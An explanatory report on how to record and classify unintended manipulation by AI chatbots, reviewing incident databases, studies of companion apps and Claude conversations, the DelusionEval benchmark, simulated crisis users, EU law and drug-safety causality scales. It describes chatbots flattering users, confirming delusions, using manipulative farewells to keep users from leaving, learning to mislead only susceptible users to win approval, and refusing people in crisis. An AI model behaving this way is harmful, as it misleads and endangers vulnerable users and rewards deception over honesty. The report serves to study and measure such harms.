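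The weekly figures don't show how long the distress lasted, either. The yearly total must be somewhere between 1.2 million people, if the same people had suicidal conversations every week, and 62 million, if they were different people each week. That difference matters to anyone planning a response.

The record also has no field for which model the users were talking to, what it said to them or how training led it to say that. The most useful clue to the cause appears only in the text of one of the record's four linked reports, a *New York Times* article about a company that "turns a dial" and unintentionally destabilises some people's minds.

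The AI Incident Database's page *Vulnerable chatbot users* lists Incident 1253 beside Incident 1192, which concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT and whose parents sued OpenAI. Each counts as one incident, so anyone who counts entries will give the two equal weight. Splitting Incident 1253 into a million records would be no better, since OpenAI published no individual cases. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that nobody has agreed how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people.

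Counting people instead of entries can also produce errors. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count harms from conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate the number of harms in each matching record. The estimate was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records, one about OpenAI's estimates and one about chatbot characters that promote self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. The second is apparently Incident 975, which concerns at least 10,000 chatbots, so the total may well combine counts of chatbots and people.

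Mengesha and colleagues then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's figures and data on how many people use chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of bad responses rose even though each conversation was less likely to contain one. From the database alone, the problem would have appeared to grow more than five-thousandfold.

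The second estimate is rough. It assumes that 0.15% of users had such conversations throughout both years and that every chatbot was like ChatGPT, and it relies on OpenAI's own grading of its models. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they found a 59% chance that use had risen while the harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining 32% of cases, the data didn't support a conclusion. Even so, the estimate includes the number of conversations in which harm could have occurred, which Incident 1253 does not.

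### Harm that never becomes news

Most AI incident records are based on news reports. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2023 were in English, and they expected the database to overrepresent newsworthy harms. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

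Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, keep a record and tell someone else. The report then has to be picked up for the database, and the case has to meet the database's definition. The chance of getting through all six filters is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car crash has a 90% chance at each filter and harm from flattery has a 30% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the flattery cases.

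Chatbot flattery is easily missed at nearly every stage of incident reporting. People enjoy it, so they may not notice it. Somebody whose business fails will probably blame the market or themselves before the chatbot that praised the idea. The evidence is in a private conversation, and showing it to a reporter means admitting that they believed the praise. The cases that do get recorded tend to end in a death or a lawsuit. A database can therefore give a fairly good picture of the worst outcomes but almost no idea of how common flattery is.

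The bias may also affect what researchers believe about who gets hurt. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two databases and found that most harmed people other than the user. That is plausible for deepfakes, where the victim is the person depicted and has good reason to complain. But in the three test cases with real products, the users themselves were harmed, and many of them liked what the assistant was doing.

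The AI Incident Database's "variants" could help a little. These are similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, which editors can attach to an existing incident even if they had no press coverage. A user could add their own experience of a flattering chatbot to an earlier record, but only if they first recognised it as harm.

Some harm would go unrecorded even with perfect reporting, because there is no single event to report. Li and colleagues point out that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly warns that its severity scale rates incidents one at a time and so misses diffuse harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Hoffmann's examples of such harm include the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

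The same can happen with advice. Suppose an assistant is slightly too encouraging and leads each of ten million users to waste 20 dollars a year on a bad idea. The total loss is 200 million dollars a year, but no user loses enough to think it worth reporting, and many would say the assistant was helpful. None of these databases would have an incident to record, though a single user's loss of 20,000 dollars might well be recorded.

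Harm can also build up within one person. Someone who asks a chatbot about every disagreement with their partner, and always hears that they are right, may become a worse partner over a year. If the couple divorces, an analyst could record the divorce as an incident, but would struggle to say which of several hundred reasonable-sounding answers led to it.

Mandatory reporting would do little to change this. Under the European Union's AI Act, harm to a person's health counts as a serious incident only if it is death or serious harm. California's law on frontier models applies to a few large developers and mainly covers catastrophic risks, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are an example of such data, and most of the calculation in the table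 above is based on them. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

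## Classifications built from what the assistant says

Researchers with access to the conversations can decide in advance which behaviours matter, label every message that shows one, and count the labels. This method doesn't depend on an attacker, a news story or anyone reporting a harm, so it can pick up flattery that the user enjoyed. The analysis of the delusional spirals used 28 codes. Other researchers have applied the method to companion apps, everyday use of Claude and simulated mental health crises.

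### When reliance becomes overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance on companion apps by the kind of reliance involved. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, for instance when users can't stop, drop their friends or let the app make important decisions for them. Studies of decision aids, such as software that suggests a diagnosis, have a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether the person accepted a wrong answer. Comfort from a companion app isn't right or wrong in that way, and setting a limit on the amount would mean deciding how much comfort is too much.

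One classification has two separate lists. The first has 14 behaviours that may be signs of overreliance, drawn from 44 papers after a search that found about 600. The second has 35 relational harms, ranging from sadness to social isolation, drawn from 69 papers on damaging relationships between people or between people and AI. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers test whether reliance and harm occur together instead of assuming it. A harm counts only if it has some link to the AI, so telling a chatbot about a bad week at work doesn't qualify.

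The data are 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers had removed another 41 that were pure storytelling. Three to five people labelled each history, and the researchers kept a label if most of them accepted it. Before the labellers discussed their disagreements, their median agreement was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure covers 36 of the 49 labels. The other 13, all harms, never appeared in the final data.

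At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63%) but only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of those messages.

The two most common behaviours, sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, account for 62% of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues consider neither harmful in itself. Four codes come closest to Nguyen and colleagues' definition of overreliance: deferring to the AI on emotional matters, calling it better than any human, no longer needing to talk to other people, and failing to stay away. These account for 109 of the 1,711 labels, or about 6%, so it would be wrong to conclude that 63% of these users relied on their companions too much.

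Relational harm appeared in 12 histories. Negative emotions were the most common type, and some followed reasonable advice. When a chatbot encouraged one woman to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself. Another felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, though a good friend might have had the same effect.

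The two lists also overlap. "Emotional dependence" is a behaviour on the first and "dependency" is a harm on the second, so a user who relies on the app for comfort can receive both labels. The two labels occurred together 11 times, but some of those cases may be one behaviour counted twice rather than evidence that dependence leads to harm.

### Finding rare behaviour

Hand labelling is too slow for millions of conversations, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open language models could detect the 14 behaviours. Their main measure was the F1 score:

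F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour, and recall is the share of messages with the behaviour that the detector finds. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector scored 0.70 or more and met a second standard that also covered messages without the behaviour. No detector did both for the other two behaviours, no longer needing other people and compulsively returning to the app, which are central to the idea of overreliance. The data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second.

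The successful results are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and settings, then used the same data to choose the best one for each behaviour and report its results. Their test sets also contained one positive message for every four negative ones, whereas most of these behaviours are much rarer in real chats.

The detector for treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example, had a precision of 63% and a recall of 79%, which means that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the negative messages. In the full data, 36 in every 1,000 user messages show this behaviour. The detector would find about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 114 others, so only one flag in five would be right. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers had filled half of the negative set with messages showing similar behaviours. But a company that interrupted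 users at every flag would needlessly annoy many people.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger study, covering 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It was a collaboration between Anthropic and academic researchers. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on scales with four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

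More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on such a short scale, because labeling every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. The researchers were also looking for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but many of the conversations they found were errors in which the roles were reversed and users made Claude call them "Master".

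### Potential and realised disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's control over a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That control makes harm possible, whether or not the doctor abuses it.

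| Type of potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The severe grade depends on the assistant's behaviour in the first row and on the user's in the other two. The researchers also graded four "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, relying on it, and being vulnerable.

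Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for the other two types was rarer, but still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% in software development.

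Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortions had occurred. Some users had ended relationships or confronted people because of a false belief. Others regretted sending a message that Claude wrote for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Realised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and realised action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). The researchers detected no cases of realised value judgement distortion.

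Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't usually go back and tell it. That seems right for action distortion. The figures for reality distortion could also be too high, because some of these users may have held the belief before they opened Claude and might have acted on it anyway. A single conversation isn't enough to tell whether that was the case.

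The study's user ratings are its most useful evidence on emergent manipulation. The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where value judgement or action distortion had actually occurred, presumably because many of those users had noticed and regretted it.

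This is what one would expect if people reward an assistant for misleading them until they find out. The ratings came from real users and support Williams and colleagues' argument. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

A company doesn't have to train on raw ratings, however. Anthropic uses a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then supplies the reward in training. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how common disempowering ones were, so its scores neither favored such answers, as users' ratings did, nor discouraged them.

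Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise was gradual, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

### Giving every model the same conversation

Different assistants attract different users, so a comparison of their logs can't show which one behaves better. A fair comparison needs every model to answer the same messages. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, built such a test from the delusional-spiral logs and published it in August 2026. It works as follows:

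1. The researchers take a stretch of up to 20 messages from a real conversation.
2. They give the tested model everything up to one of the user's messages and let it reply.
3. GPT-5.1 labels the reply yes or no for a particular behaviour, using the scoring method from the original study of the logs.
4. They discard the reply and move on to the user's next message, with the original chatbot's answers still in place.

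The test uses 589 stretches from 18 people and covers 16 of the original 28 codes. GPT-5.1 agreed only moderately with human labels (0.51). The table shows how often selected models displayed three of the behaviours. Higher figures are worse in the first two columns and better in the third.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
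| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

Scores varied widely between models, and the ranking depended on the harm being measured. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seldom endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions and romance, and GPT-5.4 did much better than either. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

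The last row exaggerates how much models have improved, because the researchers chose these stretches for the original chatbots' bad behaviour. When GPT-4o, which produced most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate across the four delusion codes was 50%, compared with 86% for the original replies. Some of that drop probably comes from picking the worst moments. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories of earlier chats that the test leaves out.

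Longer conversations made some of the behaviour worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of cases, but in 41% when it also received 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Safety tests that use short conversations can therefore underestimate how often a model would fail several hours into a spiral.

A tested model that would have challenged the user's first strange claim may have to join the conversation after another chatbot has gone along with it for nine replies. This setup has some basis in real use, since one participant in the spirals pasted text from an old chat into many new ones. But the scores measure how well a model recovers from a bad conversation, not how often it would start one. The people who wrote the messages also never saw the tested models' replies, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have helped them.

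### What simulated users can show

With invented users, researchers can study situations that would be too dangerous to create with real people. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm. There were three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for 24 combinations of age, gender and income:

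18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios

GPT-5 then wrote the users' messages, following clinical models of how each condition develops. Four models replied, producing 157,054 exchanges. Leaving out the opening messages, GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. It rated 51,693 replies, or 37% of those it judged, as making the situation worse.

Software sorted the harmful replies into groups of similar text. GPT-5-mini then read 10 to 15 examples from each group and named it. This produced fifteen failure patterns in four broad categories: escalating aggression, minimising distress, unhealthy support and enabling eating disorders.

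Some of the patterns are useful additions to the usual lists of harmful content. One consists almost entirely of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick replying "I can't help with that" to people in crisis, which a content filter would not flag. Another covers replies that romanticise a user's attachment to an AI, such as Google's Gemma 3 telling a user grieving for an earlier model that they had had a "genuine connection".

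The list of fifteen patterns is a rough taxonomy. Three of the patterns have the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress". The software compared the users' messages as well as the replies, so it sorted the replies partly by topic. For example, 94% of the replies in the eating disorder category came from the anorexia scenarios, and 87% of those in the aggression category came from the homicide scenarios. If the researchers had chosen gambling and self-neglect as two of their six conditions, they would probably have found different categories.

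One example shows both the value and weakness of the method. A simulated user mentions putting the household bills on automatic payment, writing down passwords and leaving the deed to the house in a folder for a niece. Gemma 3's reply describes this as "very practical" and brave. The scenario is about suicide, so GPT-5-mini marked the reply as harmful. An assistant should recognise that these preparations may be a sign of suicide risk and ask about it. But plenty of people put their papers in order for ordinary reasons, and GPT-5-mini had an unfair advantage because it was given the scenario, including how the story would end. Gemma 3 was not given the ending, although it had the earlier messages, which GPT-5-mini lacked.

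The simulated users also couldn't respond to the models' replies, because GPT-5 had written their messages in advance. They got worse however good the replies were. "Worsens" is therefore GPT-5-mini's prediction about a simulated person, and no clinicians had checked its judgements, a step that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend. More responsive simulated users would be an improvement, but they would still show only how a language model predicts people will react.

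The simulation does show how different models answer identical messages. On average, GPT-5's replies improved the situation 87% of the time, compared with 26% for Sao10K Euryale, a model that hobbyists use for role-play. That difference is too large to be explained by the judge, even if the judge, also an OpenAI model, is somewhat biased towards GPT-5. Smaller differences need more caution. Elderly users had 23.5% lower odds of a helpful reply than other adults, but this could reflect how GPT-5 writes elderly characters.

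### One exchange in two schemes

The table uses the relational-risk taxonomy and the disempowerment scales to code an invented exchange. A user tells an assistant that it understands them better than their sister, who thinks they would be mad to put their savings into a café. The user trusts the assistant's judgement and asks whether to do it. The assistant answers that the café can't fail and that the user should go ahead.

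| Part of the exchange | Relational risks | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| It understands the user better than the sister does | Exclusivity claim | Attachment, moderate |
| The savings and the family disagreement | Sharing private life | No code |
| The user trusts its judgement and asks what to do | Parasocial trust | Authority projection and action distortion potential, both mild |
| The café can't fail | No code | Reality distortion potential, moderate |
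| What happened to the user | No harm visible | No sign of realised harm |

The relational-risk codes leave out the assistant's bad advice because they describe how the user relates to the AI. If the assistant had instead asked how long the user could live without the savings and suggested going through the figures with the sister, the reality distortion grade would fall to "none", but all three relational-risk codes would stay the same. Neither scheme can record what happened next, so the labels would be identical whether the user owned a thriving café a year later or had lost everything.

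The schemes classify different kinds of things, so a conversion table between them wouldn't help much. Nguyen and colleagues treat dependence on an AI as both a behaviour and a harm. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a condition that makes harm more likely, and the simulations treat it as one of the illnesses that define a scenario. DelusionEval has no code for it, and the MIT incident scheme puts it under overreliance and unsafe use.

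The headline percentages are also hard to compare. The 63% for companion apps is a share of chat histories, the 0.076% for Claude is a share of conversations, and the 37% in the simulations is a share of replies. Putting them in one chart would suggest that companion apps are hundreds of times more harmful than Claude, which none of these studies tested.

The four test cases fit these schemes better than they fit the security frameworks, at least where the assistant's words are the problem.

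| Scheme | GPT-4o update | Training on simulated approval | Delusional spirals | Companion farewells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational risks | The users' reliance, not the flattery | Nothing, as there were no real users | Attachment and distress | Possibly a boundary violation |
| Delusion-linked behaviours | Sycophancy | False booking claims, as misrepresented ability | All categories | Expressions of affection at most |
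| Disempowerment | Reality distortion potential | Reality distortion potential | Severe reality distortion potential | No close match |
| Simulated crises | Encouraging risky actions | Encouraging risky actions | Reinforcing paranoia, among others | Romanticising attachment, loosely |

None of the schemes has a field for why the assistant behaved as it did, so they too would omit the reward signal behind the GPT-4o update.

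The farewells are again the hardest case. A companion that mentions one more thing before the user goes may not be distorting the user's beliefs, and the user hasn't handed over a decision, because they had already decided to leave. The closest code is "boundary violation", which covers a conversational partner who oversteps the user's emotional or behavioural limits. Nguyen and colleagues applied it once in 114 histories. All 114 came from Replika and Character.AI, where the audit of companion apps had found manipulative replies to more than a quarter of goodbyes. Perhaps few of the donated histories included a goodbye, but coders looking for signs of reliance in the user could also overlook a companion's attempts to keep the user from leaving.

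## What a taxonomy of unintended manipulation would need

The existing schemes each lose a different part of the four test cases. A taxonomy that kept every part would need nine fields.

| Field | What goes in it | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Adversary, design choice, training effect or unknown | An ATT&CK entry has to name a purpose even when nobody had one, and the incident label "unintentional" covers both flattery and a car crash |
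| Behaviour | What the assistant said or did, without a verdict | User Harm in ATLAS records that somebody suffered, but not how |
| Process harm | How the behaviour got round the user's judgement, if it did | A manipulative farewell has no place in a database until somebody gets hurt |
| Outcome harm | What happened to the person afterwards | DISARM codes don't show whether a message affected anyone |
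| Pattern | The stretch of conversation, or the set of users, in which the behaviour shows | Someone who codes one reply at a time may find nothing wrong |
| User's situation | What made the user easier to influence at the time | An average can hide a susceptible minority |
| Product version | The model, its date and its standing instructions | Incident 1253 has no field for the model involved |
| Exposure | How many people used that version, and for how long | One entry can stand for one person or a million |
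| Causal evidence | A grade for each step from cause to harm | The OECD's classifier accepts "directly or indirectly" and never has to choose |

### Where the behaviour came from

The source field needs careful definitions, because everything a model does follows from somebody's choices. "Design choice" should mean that somebody asked for the behaviour, as when a developer tells a companion app to stop users from leaving. "Training effect" should mean that training produced the behaviour without anybody asking for it. The flattery in the GPT-4o update is a training effect, because OpenAI chose to add user ratings to the reward but, as far as anyone knows, did not ask for flattery. The farewells stay under "unknown" until somebody sees the developers' instructions.

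The taxonomy also needs separate values for "unknown" and "no adversary". In ATLAS, an unknown actor is an attacker nobody has identified, so that value cannot describe a product that nobody attacked.

Under "training effect", an investigator will want more detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's mistake to the way managers ran the airline. Their chain for AI agents has three kinds of cause:

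- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice, understand or decide correctly.

Ezell and colleagues use the GPT-4o update as an example of a system factor and point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. The update fits less well as a cognitive error, because an agent makes a cognitive error when it fails at its intended task, and GPT-4o was probably succeeding at part of what its training rewarded.

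A badly chosen reward can count as a system factor or a contextual one, since it belongs to the agent but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a cause in whichever category best points to a remedy. That is good advice for one investigation, but it would make counts across investigations unreliable, because two analysts could classify the same reward differently. A taxonomy therefore needs a fixed rule. One option is to classify anything the developer would fix by retraining as a system factor.

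The source field should also include the decisions that let a training effect reach the public, such as those made at a launch meeting. Otherwise, the record would list only the reward signal as the source.

### Why behaviour and effect need separate fields

The best evidence that analysts can't infer damage by counting manipulative messages comes from Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning people over to a public policy. In one version of the instructions, they told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the same goal but didn't mention manipulation, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

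A language model then checked the replies from the policy studies for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. The 8.8% figure is relevant to emergent manipulation, though the tested model was still pursuing a goal someone else had given it.

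The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the number of replies containing cues, but the policy studies found no significant difference between the two versions in how often participants changed their minds, signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus. In the studies on other topics, the instruction sometimes had an effect. It strengthened more people's existing views about an investment and led more people to switch their preference between two food supplements.

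Among individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other groups correlated with more. People may notice and resist guilt trips, or the model may use them when its arguments are already failing. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of cues they tested.

The control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the study compares a chatbot with another kind of persuasion and can't show what people would have done without either. It also left out mental health, companionship and romance, where the worst test cases happened. Still, the study is a good reason not to let an analyst fill in the outcome field from the transcript.

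A taxonomy would also need to separate behaviour from process harm, because identifying a process harm means evaluating the behaviour, not just describing it. A supporter and a critic of companion apps could both accept the description "The companion said it had one more thing to tell the user". Whether that message bypassed the user's judgement depends on what the user had just said and wanted.

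### The pattern and the person in it

Xu and colleagues point out that the same warm reply can console one user and strengthen another's delusion. A record therefore has to cover more than the reply. The pattern field could give the dates, the number of messages, the user's beliefs at the start and end, and how the assistant's answers changed in between. An investigator would learn more from "Agreed with the claim in 5 of the first 20 replies and 19 of the last 20" (invented figures) than from any one of those 40 replies.

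Some patterns instead span multiple users. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot encouraged harmful habits in a few susceptible users and gave everyone else sound advice. Someone reading one of the harmful conversations would see the bad advice, but would need to compare it with other users' conversations to see that the chatbot had learned whom to give it to.

Xu and colleagues object to recording susceptibility by group, such as children, older people or psychiatric patients, because the list of groups never ends and the groups overlap. Their example is a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, which leaves it unclear which group's rules apply. People also become more or less susceptible over time. Someone who was fine in January may be at risk by March because they have lost a job.

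They propose to classify the situation instead. A situation combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and features of the product such as memory or constant availability. They describe five types: physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational. In a cognitive situation, for instance, the conversation may distort the user's beliefs, and one sign of this is that the user keeps asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion.

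This makes a better field than a group label, since an analyst can find most of it in the log and doesn't need a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues keep some role for groups, particularly minors. An AI companion may shape what a child expects from relationships without any sign of it in the conversation, so the record should include the user's age if known.

A susceptibility field could easily become a way of blaming the user, but keeping it separate from the source field should help. For example, grief can make flattery more dangerous without being its source.

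### Versions and numbers of users

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, all under the same name. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A user harmed that week could have told a researcher only the product and the date. Even the date may not identify the version, since companies test new versions on a few users while everyone else keeps the old one. The developer therefore has to supply the version.

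The developer also has to supply the number of people exposed. Ten reports of harm would be alarming if a product had a thousand users, but with a hundred million users they might mean very little, or that hardly anyone reports harm. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress are useful largely because they are shares of a known population.

### Unintended manipulation in European law

Dropping intent from the definition raises a fair worry. If a taxonomy asked only whether an assistant had changed somebody's mind, every good teacher would be a manipulator. The European Union's AI Act contains a ban that covers unintended manipulation but leaves most influence alone, because it has other conditions. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice only if all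 of the following are true:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
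4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", even though "purposefully" seems to bring back the intent that "effect" had removed. A system might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. It might also learn to game human feedback, as the chatbot did in the simulated training.

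The ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. In the Commission's example, a provider offers a well-being chatbot meant to keep people healthy, but it pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, and one has a heart attack. The ban would still apply if the provider could have expected some users to follow the advice and had taken no suitable measures to prevent the harm.

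In effect, questions about what the company could have foreseen and what it did about it replace the question of intent. A taxonomy can record both as facts. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and had no test for it before launch. To find the update illegal, a regulator would also need evidence that the flattery distorted people's decisions and was reasonably likely to do them significant harm. OpenAI's accounts contain no such evidence about particular users.

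The fourth condition suits a ban better than a taxonomy. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the European Commission wants the condition read narrowly. The Commission considers the scale, duration and reversibility of the harm and how vulnerable the people are, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. Slightly bad advice that costs ten million users $20 each would probably not qualify, and neither would a companion app that keeps a user for another 90 seconds. A database should include both cases and record their severity in the outcome field.

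The Commission separates manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness, accurate information and consent. For example, it would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques on learners who know about them and have agreed. It also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, but this criterion doesn't help much when there is no manipulator.

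A practical test doesn't need to consider motives. It can check whether a model's answer changes when the facts change, and whether it changes when only what the user hopes to hear does. Suppose a user describes a café that has too few customers to pay its rent. A model that gives sound advice becomes more positive if the number of customers doubles, and gives the same forecast whether the user sounds eager or doubtful. If the model is flattering the user, its forecast changes with the user's eagerness and hardly at all with the number of customers. Anyone with access to the model can run both comparisons.

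The test doesn't work when the right answer depends on what the user hopes for, as in choosing a holiday. For companion apps, a similar comparison would show whether the companion has "one more thing" to say mainly when people try to leave.

### How drug safety works without a culprit

Medicine has long dealt with unintended harm from drugs sold in good faith and taken as directed. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) defines an adverse drug reaction as a harmful and unintended response to a drug at a normal dose. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), for example, left the market in 2004 after safety monitoring revealed a higher risk of cardiovascular problems.

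The process starts when a doctor or patient reports a suspected reaction, without having to prove that the drug caused it. An assessor then looks at the timing, other possible causes, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug (dechallenge), and whether the problem came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge).

A chatbot user can stop too, or the company can replace the model. OpenAI's rollback worked like a dechallenge on a huge number of people at once, but the company's accounts of it describe how the model's answers changed, not how users fared. Even with that information, the result could be hard to interpret, because someone who gives up a chatbot during a crisis may also see a doctor or move back in with family that week. Some harms, such as lost savings, also don't reverse when the user stops.

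Researchers should not re-expose a recovering patient to a chatbot that may have made them ill, but they can send the withdrawn model the same messages again and see whether the behaviour returns. This tests whether the model causes the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour made the patient ill.

Drug assessors don't have to answer yes or no. The most widely used grades come from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Adapted to a delusion that developed during chatbot use, they might read like this:

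| Grade | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the delusion, it fades when the user stops and, if anyone has tested this, it returns when the user resumes |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely and the user improves after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or something else could also explain the delusion |
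| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The grades aren't tied to drugs. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* applies them to a treatment that uses threads under the skin.

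Another method, the Naranjo scale, turns the judgement into points. A hypothetical user would score 2 points for developing a delusion after starting to use a chatbot, 1 for getting worse as the hours of use increase, 1 for improving after stopping and 1 for having a hospital record of the episode. If a history of mania could explain the delusion, the user loses a point and the total is 4, which means "possible". If nothing else could explain it, the user gains 2 points instead and the total is 7, which means "probable".

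So the grade depends heavily on whether the person might have fallen ill anyway, which Moore and colleagues couldn't tell from the logs of delusional spirals. The cut-offs would also need revising, because one of the ten questions is about a placebo and another is about the drug's concentration in the blood.

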